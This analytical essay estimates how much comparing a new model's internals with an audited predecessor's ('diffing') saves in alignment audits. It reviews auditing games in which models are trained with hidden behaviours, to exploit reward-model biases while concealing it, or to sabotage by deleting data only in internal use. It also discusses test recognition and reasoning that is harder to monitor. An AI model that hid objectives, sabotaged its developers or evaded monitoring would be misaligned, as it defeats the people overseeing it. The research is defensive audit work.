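The average saving of 22% for DeepSeek's mix of releases depends on assumed inputs. The weakest assumption is that investigation takes 30 units in every row, whether or not auditors have a diff. Counting features can't improve that estimate, because investigators spend their time reading transcripts, following false leads and working out what a result means. A direct test would be to plant known changes in a model, give matched auditors the same budget with and without the diff, and compare how long they take to find the changes.

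### Designing the comparison

The experiment starts with an already audited model and its dictionary, labels, validations and written findings. Researchers train the model further to produce a set of successors, all with the same ordinary post-training and most with one planted change. The post-training adds the kind of harmless changes found in a real release. Without them, the planted change would be the only difference between the original and a successor, and almost any diff would reveal it.

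Some of the planted problems should be hard for a diff to find. One successor might flatter users openly, while another has a bias that rarely shows in its answers. In a third, a familiar feature could keep its meaning but gain a new effect, as often happened in Claude Mythos Preview. A few problems should already exist in the old model, since a comparison is unlikely to reveal those. The people who plant the problems shouldn't take part in the audits, and the auditors shouldn't know how many successors have one.

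Two groups of auditors would be enough to measure the total saving, but not to explain it. A fuller design has five:

| Group | What the auditors get |
|---|---|
| Fresh | The new model and the usual tools, including a new dictionary |
| Old report | The same, plus the findings of the earlier audit |
| Diff | The same as the old-report group, plus the diff |
| Sham diff | The same as the diff group, but with randomly chosen features listed as changed |
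| Output comparison | The same as the old-report group, plus a language model's summary of how the two models' responses differ |

Comparing the diff group with the fresh group gives the total saving. The old-report group shows how much of that saving comes from knowing what earlier auditors found. The sham diff measures how much, if at all, a short list helps auditors organise their work regardless of its content. The output comparison is the strong alternative to the diff, because it also looks for changes but never uses the models' internals. The effort of preparing a diff or an output comparison is included in the total for the group that receives it.

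### Equal success and equal false alarms

The average time to detection can mislead when it leaves out the plants that auditors miss. Suppose half of the plants take 2 hours to find and the other half take 20. Auditors without a diff find them all, in an average of 11 hours. Auditors with a diff find only the easy half, in an average of 2 hours. The average is 82% lower with the diff, although the diff didn't help auditors find any plant sooner.

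Researchers can avoid this by fixing the success rate $q$ and the false-alarm rate $\phi$ and measuring the time $T$ that each group needs to reach them:

$$S_{measured} = 1 - \frac{X + T_{diff}(q,\phi)}{T_{fresh}(q,\phi)}$$

If the group without the diff finds 60% of the planted problems after 40 hours, and the group with the diff finds 60% after 24 hours plus 6 hours to prepare the diff, the totals are 40 and 30 hours, a saving of 25%. Audits that never find the planted problem count as failures. If the group with the diff can't reach 60% within the budget, the test shows no saving at that success rate, even if its successful audits were fast.

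Researchers measure the false-alarm rate in a no-change condition, where successors get the ordinary post-training but no planted problem. Auditors attach a confidence to each problem they report, and researchers set a cutoff for each group so that all groups raise alarms on the same share of these successors, say 10%. Without this step, the diff group could look faster just because a long list of changed features gives it more to report. Ordinary post-training can also introduce real problems, so someone has to check each apparent false alarm before counting it.

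### How many models and runs

The standard formula for comparing two success rates, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives the number of independent audits for each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 35% one takes 167 audits per group. But repeated audits of the same model are not independent, because some planted behaviours are easy for any auditor to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent audit each of 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. With chat tools alone, the agent identified a planted behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified undue deference to users in only 17 of 64.

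If $m$ runs on one model have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of runs grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 16 runs per model and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the factor is 8.5, and each group needs about 1,420 runs on 89 models. With four runs per model, each group needs only 420 runs, on 105 models. It is therefore better to spend money on planting more changes than on repeating audits. Giving every group the same models further reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty between models then partly cancel out.

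If the true false-alarm rate is 10%, 100 independent audits in the no-change condition would estimate it to within about 6 percentage points. The audits should cover many different clean successors for the same reason.

Experiments of this size are affordable with AI agents but likely too expensive with human auditors. A smaller human trial could have each auditor work on several models, some with the diff and some without, in a balanced order. Nobody should audit the same successor twice, since the second audit would be much easier. The human trial is still important because an agent's saving in tokens may not match a person's saving in hours.

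### What auditing games have measured

Researchers call an exercise like this an auditing game, in which one team plants a problem and another tries to find it. A well-known 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues uses a single model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark allows broader conclusions because it has 14 behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation.

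Sheshadri and colleagues made the models by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on either conversations that demonstrate a behaviour or invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write up to 25,000 tokens before it had to submit ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

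| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many raw texts to complete | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes the openings of answers | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

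The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that use them helped on the easiest targets, the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of target. The agent's SAE tool listed the strongest features on 50 general prompts, so the agent had to sort through many features unrelated to the planted behavior.

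The benchmark also shows why a good result for a diffing method doesn't guarantee a saving. Sheshadri and colleagues found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which tools that produced useful evidence on their own often failed to help the agent because it used them too little, couldn't separate signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. *Delta-Crosscoder*'s ten successes out of ten came from tests of the tool alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence.

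None of the 13 sets of tools lets the agent compare the target with the original Llama model, so the benchmark doesn't test diffing. Sheshadri and colleagues released the models and the agent, so researchers could add that test fairly easily, but they would also have to change the scoring. The agent gets ten guesses per run with no penalty for false alarms, and there is no clean model on which to count them.

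*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) comes closer to comparing audits with and without a diff. Its agents had to identify what a model had been fine-tuned for, and some received an analysis of the average difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. Agents with the analysis could interact with the models either zero or five times, and agents without it could do so zero, five or 50 times. With other factors held constant, access to the analysis clearly raised the agents' grades, while using GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent made no clear difference.

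This is good evidence that a diff can help an investigator, at least after narrow fine-tuning. But broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat model left little or no detectable trace, and a new release is much more like that. The experiment also measured answer quality, so it doesn't show how much sooner an agent with the diff would reach a given grade. The agents without the diff had no comparison of outputs either, so a simpler diff might have done as well.

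### A diff that uses only outputs

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that compare models through their responses. Both give the two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. A program then groups similar differences, and a language model turns each group into a hypothesis such as "Model A gives shorter answers".

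The second method passes the responses through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looks for features that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's. These features belong to the reader, so the experiment doesn't compare a diff of the audited models' internals with a diff of their outputs.

A language model scored each hypothesis by judging 500 new pairs of responses. Frequency, $f$, is the share of pairs in which the described difference appears, and accuracy, $acc$, is the share of those pairs in which it appears in the expected direction. The two methods scored about the same on both measures, though the simpler method usually described behaviour at a higher level. For a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method reported that the new model uses tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.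 The share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

The researchers kept frequency and accuracy separate because an earlier kind of score combines them:

$$\text{score} = f\,(2\,acc - 1)$$

Their results show that an auditor who ranks differences by this score could overlook dangerous advice, because it would rank far below answer length. One hypothesis was that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave unethical or dangerous advice more often than the original. It had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, and scored 0.034. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers had 94.2% accuracy and a frequency of 82.6%, and scored 0.73.

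Another model was fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this change but detected real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never stated the assumption in response to their prompts, and they think access to its internals could plausibly have revealed it. An internal diff has the best chance of beating the output comparison on planted changes of this kind. When a planted change shows in ordinary answers, the output comparison may do just as well without a crosscoder or a difference-SAE.

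None of these experiments measures hours saved per release. Sheshadri and colleagues measured success within a fixed budget, the study of activation differences measured the quality of agents' answers, and Kempf and colleagues measured how well hypotheses held up on new text.

### The diff in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what auditors do with a diff before a real release. Anthropic compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model on the four sets of misalignment tests on which feature 462980 rose, and also on a sycophancy test, random chat questions and ordinary pretraining documents.

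On the misalignment tests, activations rose for features representing fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety, as well as for the one representing fake or suspicious content. For one set of tests, the auditors measured activations only on the prompts. The model's own remarks about being tested couldn't have caused that rise, because it hadn't written any yet.

The controls helped the auditors interpret these results. Activations hardly changed on pretraining documents. They changed a lot on random chat questions, but mostly in features for conversation formatting. On the sycophancy test, features for factual explanation became more active, which fits the behavioural finding that the model had become less sycophantic. On the misalignment tests, features for mystical, often harmful AI characters and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs became less active, which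 Anthropic took as a sign of real improvement.

Most of the list was less useful. The published rankings give the ten largest increases on each of six datasets, or 60 entries. A person had rewritten the labels of 13 entries, which cover only five features. Many of the others describe colons in structured data, JavaScript code or fragments of words. Someone had to read through such entries to find the few that mattered, and that reading counts toward the effort of the diff.

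The follow-up took more work. The auditors used a second method, logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' predictions. Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next token:

$$\text{logits}_{amplified} = \text{logits}_{new} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{new} - \text{logits}_{old})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, $\alpha = -1$ gives the old one, and $\alpha = 1$ doubles the new model's differences from the old one. The auditors compared the final model with an earlier snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Remarks that a scenario looked like a test were more frequent in the amplified model's output and often came earlier. The steering experiments described in the first section then tested whether this recognition affected behaviour.

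It's hard to say how much effort the diff saved. The auditors focused on whether the model recognised tests partly because of the diff and partly because the model had been mentioning tests more often as training went on, so behavioural testing alone might have led them to the same question. The SAE comparison also covered two snapshots from one training run, which is easier than comparing two releases. Anthropic believes the model may have been able to recognise tests from near the start of post-training, and that this recognition later became more prominent. The auditors found that change by ranking features by activation, and would probably have missed it if they had only listed new features.

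### When a translator replaces the dictionary

The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Anthropic now uses in its audits have no fixed list of features, so a diff has no labelling to save. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they work. One language model receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes an explanation $z$. A second reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training the pair minimises

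$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

Both models start as copies of the audited model, but the second is cut off at the layer being studied. The researchers first fine-tune them on summaries written by Claude, because the explanations are nonsense without this step. Reinforcement learning then rewards explanations that let the second model rebuild the activation accurately. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variation in activations.

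Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the auditing game designed by Marks and colleagues. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented research describing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 won if it established that the target knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon.

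Agents with an NLA could identify this root cause without searching the training data. SAEs trained on the same general text didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, but not of those that could search only the pretraining data, where a plain search worked well. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. The test measured whether agents succeeded, not how long they took, and it didn't compare the model with an earlier one.

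Training an NLA instead of a dictionary makes $D$ much larger. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. At the assumed $10 an hour, that costs $5,760, compared with under $150 for the dictionary in the worked example. Gemma 3 27B is three times as large as the model in that example, which accounts for only part of the difference.

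When two releases share a base, auditors may be able to avoid most of this work by reusing the predecessor's NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. The saving would come from the earlier audit and wouldn't require a diff. But a reused NLA might fail on concepts that only the new model has learned. In the auditing game, the NLA could describe the invented research even though its training text never mentioned it, and the researchers think the knowledge came from the weights it had copied from the target. An NLA copied from the predecessor would lack that knowledge, and nobody seems to have tested whether it could still describe such concepts.

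Auditors could build a diff from NLAs by explaining the same tokens in both models and asking a language model to compare the explanations. Each explanation is about 500 tokens, so sampling 50 positions from each of 1,000 transcripts would take 25 million output tokens for one model and 50 million for two. Explanations often contain false details, and two explanations of the same activation can differ. Auditors would therefore need a same-model control, comparing two sets of explanations of the old model to estimate how many differences are noise. They should compare themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, because these are more reliable than single details.

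### If neurons need no dictionary

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has challenged the need for dictionaries altogether. Researchers turned to dictionaries because many neurons, the individual units in a network's layers, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread the evidence. In the early image model that persuaded much of the field of this, problems with the architecture had made the last layers look incoherent. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, but with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

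For language models, the evidence is preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns against treating the new percentages as precise, because they depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what qualifies as a single job.

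If the claim holds, $D$ falls almost to zero in a fresh audit. For releases that share a base, $X$ falls too. Neuron 17 in the old model starts out as neuron 17 in the new one, so auditors can compare the two neurons by running both models on the same text. They also wouldn't need a separate search for exclusive features, because every neuron is already on the list.

In the 100-unit example, a fresh audit would take 80 units without the dictionary. With new post-training, a diff-based audit might take 1 unit for the comparison, 2 for labels, 17 for validation and 30 for investigation, or 50 in total. The diff would still save 30 units, but the percentage saved would rise from 30% to 37.5% because the fresh audit is smaller.

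Labelling and scoring Qwen3-32B's roughly 1.6 million neurons at $0.0235 each would still cost about $38,500, or twice that if positive and negative activity need separate labels. Neuron numbers also wouldn't carry over to a new base model, because training from random weights can put the same function in any neuron. Matching neurons might be easier than matching dictionary features, though, because auditors could look for pairs of neurons that are active on the same text without first learning a rotation.

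The most direct published reply to the claim, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), concerns the choice of text. In it, the LessWrong user testingthewaters summarises a companion post from Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The user praises the work but asks which prompts and documents the results come from, and suggests repeating the tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense text and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. The user adds that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

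The reply has no experiments, so it doesn't refute Goodfire's result. But its objection matters for audits, because dangerous behaviour may appear only on unusual text. A label that fits a neuron on ordinary documents could fail on a jailbreak, and a diff run on ordinary documents would carry that label over unchanged. Until someone tests the neurons on the harder texts, auditors shouldn't assume that $D$ is zero.

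### When audits start from incidents

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models into components and fully explaining them. The team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*.

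Such an investigation starts from a troubling transcript, as the white-box analysis of Claude Mythos 5.1 did, so a dictionary-wide list of changes is much less useful. If auditors skip the dictionary and its labels, and the other terms in the 100-unit example stay the same, the fresh audit takes 60 units. The diff-based audit for new post-training still takes 70, and it breaks even only if the diff shortens the investigation by a third.

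A narrower diff might manage that, for example by showing when a behaviour first appeared in training. In the auditing game with the hidden objective, agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the pretraining data. The agents with access to all the data expected the problem to come from post-training and mostly searched there, but the invented research was in the pretraining data. Comparing snapshots from before and after post-training could have corrected that assumption early, using only the activations on a few relevant transcripts.

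Lindsey also gives a reason to expect internal comparisons to become more valuable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, more changes will resemble the assumption about the user's gender that both output-based methods missed. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on newer models, since an output comparison that works as well as an internal diff today might work less well within a few releases.

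## A worked estimate over three releases

Suppose auditors have examined one model in full, and its developer then releases three more. The first two keep the old model's pretrained base, and the third has a new one. Auditors can estimate what three diffs would save by putting a dollar price on every term of the cost formula. Pricing in dollars also corrects the earlier 100-unit example, which assigned labels a fifth of the effort of a fresh audit. At recent prices, labels account for about 1%.

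### The inputs

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New dictionary | $20,000 | Assumed, for a large model |
| Labels | 100,000 at $0.05 each | Assumed, within the range of measured prices |
| Validations | 2,000 at $75 each | Assumed |
| Investigation | $200,000 | Assumed |
| Crosscoder | $40,000 | Calculated, as twice a new dictionary |
| Features that need new labels | 10% with the same base, 60% with a new one | Assumed |
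| Validated features that changed | 20% with the same base, 80% with a new one | Assumed |
| Rechecks of carried-over validations | 300 | Calculated, from the sampling rule for a failure rate below 1% |

At an assumed $150 an hour, $75 pays for half an hour of a researcher's time and $200,000 for about 33 working weeks.

The 80% figure for a new base is high because a feature's effects transfer less reliably than its meaning. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature's direction matched the text that activates it and the output it promotes. The scores in one model had correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48 with those in another. These models came from different developers, so 80% may be too pessimistic for two bases from the same developer.

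### The three releases

| Cost | Fresh audit | Each same-base release | New-base release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary or crosscoder | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Labels | $5,000 | $500 | $3,000 |
| Validation | $150,000 | $52,500 | $142,500 |
| Investigation | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $375,000 | $293,000 | $385,500 |
| Saving | | 21.9% | −2.8% |

Three fresh audits would cost $1,125,000. Using a crosscoder for every release would bring the total down to $971,500, a saving of 13.6%. Using crosscoders for the first two releases and auditing the third afresh would save 14.6%.

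If a release uses the same base model as the previous one, auditors could replace the crosscoder with a $4,000 adaptation of the old dictionary. This would reduce the total to $257,000 and raise the saving to 31.5%. Adding a difference-SAE to look for new features would cost as much as a new dictionary and lower the saving to 26.1%.

The $4,000 adaptation cost is also uncertain. Kissane and colleagues adapted a dictionary with less than 1% of the training text that a new one needed, which would make $4,000 too high. The timings from Ognev and colleagues suggest it is too low. Attaching a new model to their frozen dictionary took 45 to 67 minutes on one graphics card, while training the original dictionary for four models took about four hours, or an hour per model. If adaptation takes about as much compute as training, the saving comes from reusing validations and, to a small extent, labels,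 with almost none from compute. Even if adaptation cost as much as a new dictionary, the same-base saving would still be 27.2%.

### Replacing assumed prices with published ones

Chip time is much less expensive than the $10 an hour assumed earlier. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Longer contracts have cost less, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price for a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

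Several papers report how long their training runs took:

| Source | What the researchers trained | Chip time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) | One SAE on 1.5 billion tokens | 12 H100-hours | $35 |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) | One SAE on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B | 116 A100-hours | $116 |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | One SAE on one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 352 A100-hours | $352 |
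| *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) | A crosscoder for two checkpoints of one model | 6 A100-hours | $6 |

The costs assume a price of $1 an hour for the A100, an older Nvidia chip, as *FADE* (2025) did. The two SAEs in *Teach the Way It Thinks* used the same text and models of similar size, yet one took three times as much chip time as the other. Model size alone is therefore a poor guide to the cost of an SAE.

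These figures cover successful runs only. Ognev and colleagues used about 260 GPU-hours for all their experiments, including baselines and failed attempts, which is 65 times as many as the main run took. Larger models also cost more. Collecting activations once for a model 100 times the size of the 9-billion-parameter one in the earlier example would take about 1,250 H100-hours, or $3,700. A few attempts and some engineering time could bring that to $20,000, so the assumed price is reasonable for a frontier model and far too high for a small one.

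Labels have also become much cheaper. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million features for $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Even at the old price of about $0.13 per feature, 100,000 labels would cost only $13,300. At the January 2026 price of $0.0235 for writing and scoring a label, they would cost $2,350.

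The estimate can now use published prices for a small model. Taking the most expensive SAE in the table, at $352, and doubling it for a crosscoder gives these results:

| Cost | Fresh audit | Each same-base release | New-base release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary or crosscoder | $352 | $704 | $704 |
| Labels | $2,350 | $235 | $1,410 |
| Validation | $150,000 | $52,500 | $142,500 |
| Investigation | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
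| Total | $352,702 | $253,439 | $344,614 |
| Saving | | 28.1% | 2.3% |

The combined saving over three releases rises from 13.6% to 19.5%, and the new-base release now shows a small gain instead of a loss. Adapting the old dictionary would now save only about $600 more than a crosscoder.

The published prices account for only $2,702 of the $352,702, or less than 1%. The rest is validation and investigation, for which there are no comparable published prices. The closest check is a Chamber of Commerce estimate, cited by the US telecommunications policy agency NTIA, that AI audits cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The total here is in that range, but the check is very rough. The estimate was not specific to interpretability, and another group told NTIA that the costs are modest compared with those of developing a system.

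### What decides the result

With the original $20,000 dictionary, a crosscoder adds $20,000 to the cost of a same-base audit and saves $4,500 on labels. To recover the remaining $15,500, auditors need to skip 207 validations at $75 each. In the example, the diff lets them skip 1,300, so several inputs can be quite wrong before the saving disappears.

The next table shows how the 21.9% saving for a same-base release with a crosscoder changes when we vary one input at a time.

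| Input and starting value | Lower value | Higher value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per validation, $75 | $25: 6.2% | $150: 34.2% | $12 |
| Changed share of validated features, 20% | 10%: 25.9% | 50%: 9.9% | 75% |
| Rechecks, 300 | None: 27.9% | All 1,600: −4.1% | 1,393 |
| Cost of investigation, $200,000 | $100,000: 29.8% | $400,000: 14.3% | None |
| Features that need new labels, 10% | None: 22.0% | All: 20.7% | None |
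| Dictionary, $20,000, with the crosscoder at twice the price | $352: 28.6% | $60,000: 10.1% | $102,000 |

Relabeling all of the features instead of none changes the saving by just over one percentage point. The changed share of the whole dictionary, which most diffing papers report, therefore has almost no effect on the saving, which depends far more on the changed share of validated features.

Two moderately unfavourable inputs can together remove almost all of the saving, even when neither would do so alone. For example, if a validation costs $25 and half of the validated features changed, the saving is 0.7%.

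The number of validations in the fresh audit matters just as much. The example uses 2,000, far more than the fourteen directions Anthropic suppressed in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit. With fourteen validations at $75 each, all repeated for the new model, auditors lose 6.9% if they use a crosscoder and save 9.1% if they adapt the old dictionary. Auditors with only a few findings to carry over have little to gain from an expensive diff, unless it shortens the investigation or finds something new.

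### More layers

Suppose auditors cover several layers, each with its own $20,000 dictionary and 100,000 labels, but total validations stay at 2,000. Each added layer increases the extra cost of the crosscoders by $20,000 and saves only $4,500 on labels. The same-base saving falls to 7.9% with four layers and becomes a 2.1% loss with seven. With adapted dictionaries at $4,000 each, the saving rises to 39.9% with four layers. These estimates assume that costs grow in proportion to the number of layers, although one run of the model can supply activations for all of them.

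At published prices for a small model, covering more layers increases the saving even with crosscoders. Training new dictionaries for all 42 layers of the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 97 H100-hours, or less than $300, and crosscoders would take about twice that. Labels would cost $98,700. If auditors could reuse 90% of them, the saving would be 41%, but that reuse rate is optimistic for new crosscoders. If 59% of the crosscoders' features had no match in the old dictionary, as in the earlier illustration, the saving would be 31%.

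### When the new base breaks even

A diff for the new-base release saves only $2,000 on labels, so auditors need to avoid 240 validations to recover the crosscoder's $20,000 cost. In the example they avoid 100. If they repeat all 2,000 validations, as the evidence on new bases suggests they should, the loss grows from 2.8% to 4.8%.

Small changes in the inputs can eliminate the loss or turn it into a saving. If auditors kept the old model's activations, so that a crosscoder of equal quality cost 40% more than a new dictionary instead of 100%, they would save 0.4%. They would break even if 73% of the validated features had changed instead of 80%, or if validations cost $180 each. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the saving for a new base model is best treated as roughly zero.

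The average over a series of releases is less fragile. Crosscoders save $82,000 on a release that keeps the same base model and lose $10,500 on one that changes it, so they save money overall as long as at least one release in eight keeps its base.

### Shortening the investigation

As long as the investigation stays at $200,000, no diff can save more than 46.7%, even if it costs nothing and no feature has changed:

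$$S_{max} = 1 - \frac{200{,}000}{375{,}000} \approx 0.467$$

With a $40,000 crosscoder, the limit is 36%. Auditors can exceed these limits only if the diff also shortens the investigation:

| Change in investigation | Saving, same base | Saving, new base |
|---|---|---|
| 25% longer | 8.5% | −16.1% |
| Unchanged | 21.9% | −2.8% |
| 10% shorter | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| 25% shorter | 35.2% | 10.5% |
| 50% shorter | 48.5% | 23.9% |

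The diff's effect on the length of the investigation is the input most worth measuring. For a new base, auditors break even if the diff shortens the investigation by just over 5%, or less than two of the 33 working weeks. With the same base, they lose money only if the diff makes the investigation more than 41% longer, perhaps because they have to read through many meaningless changes. Shortening the investigation by 10% saves $20,000, as much as the extra cost of the crosscoder.

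### When AI agents do the work

An agent could make validation much less expensive. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured a cost of $0.0061 per feature for their label-testing agent with GPT-4o mini and projected $0.124 with GPT-5.4. The projection may be too low, because the same method gives $0.0019 for GPT-4o mini, less than a third of the measured cost. A similar error would put GPT-5.4 at about $0.41. These tests mostly check what activates a feature, and steering is optional. A budget of $0.75 per validation, a hundredth of the original price, would leave some room to add a steering test.

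If each validation costs $0.75, the 2,000 in a fresh audit cost only $1,500, so a diff can save almost nothing on validation. A crosscoder for a same-base release then costs 6.4% more than a fresh audit. An adapted dictionary still saves 9.5%. Auditors might test more features at this lower price. If they validated all 100,000 features in a fresh audit, and the diff let them validate only the 10% that changed plus 300 rechecks, the crosscoder would save 17.3%.

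Investigation may also become cheaper. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* warns that people working without AI help may be unable to keep up as developers produce more models and each audit has more to cover. If agents also did the investigation at a hundredth of the price, a fresh audit would cost $28,500, most of it for the dictionary. A crosscoder would then raise the cost by 51%, while an adapted dictionary would lower it by 75%, or about $21,500 per release. That saving is small enough that a developer might prefer to pay for the fresh audit and avoid the risk of relying on old results.

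### Checking someone else's estimate

Anyone who reads a claim that diffing saves a certain percentage can check six things:

1. **Baseline.** Find out what the auditors would have done without the diff. A comparison with a full dictionary audit makes the saving look larger if they would really have run a few targeted tests. A demanding alternative is the helper-model prompting that did best in the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues.

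2. **Units.** Look for compute and researcher time as separate figures. In the example, a same-base diff saves 650 hours of validation and $4,500 in labelling but uses $20,000 more compute. An auditor without access to many chips may not be able to make that trade.

3. **Same-model control.** Check how much seems to change when the model hasn't. The control needs the same settings as the real comparison, because Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries agree less when more features are active at once, and less in the earliest and last layers. It also needs enough text. When Ognev and colleagues increased their sample from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of the features that had seemed specific to one model still did.

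4. **Recheck rate.** Ask how many carried-over validations the auditors repeated, how they chose them and how many failed. Skipping all 300 rechecks would raise the saving in the example from 21.9% to 27.9%, but the auditors would have no evidence that the old results still hold.

5. **Type of release.** Check whether the models share a pretrained base, and whether an average over several releases includes any with a new one. The same method saves 21.9% in one case and loses 2.8% in the other.

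6. **Equal detection.** Look for a test in which both kinds of audit had to find the same planted problems with the same rate of false alarms. Some of the problems should appear only in particular settings. For a blind test of its own audits, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, and they generally did so only when used inside Anthropic. A diff that runs both models on ordinary public conversations could miss such a change.
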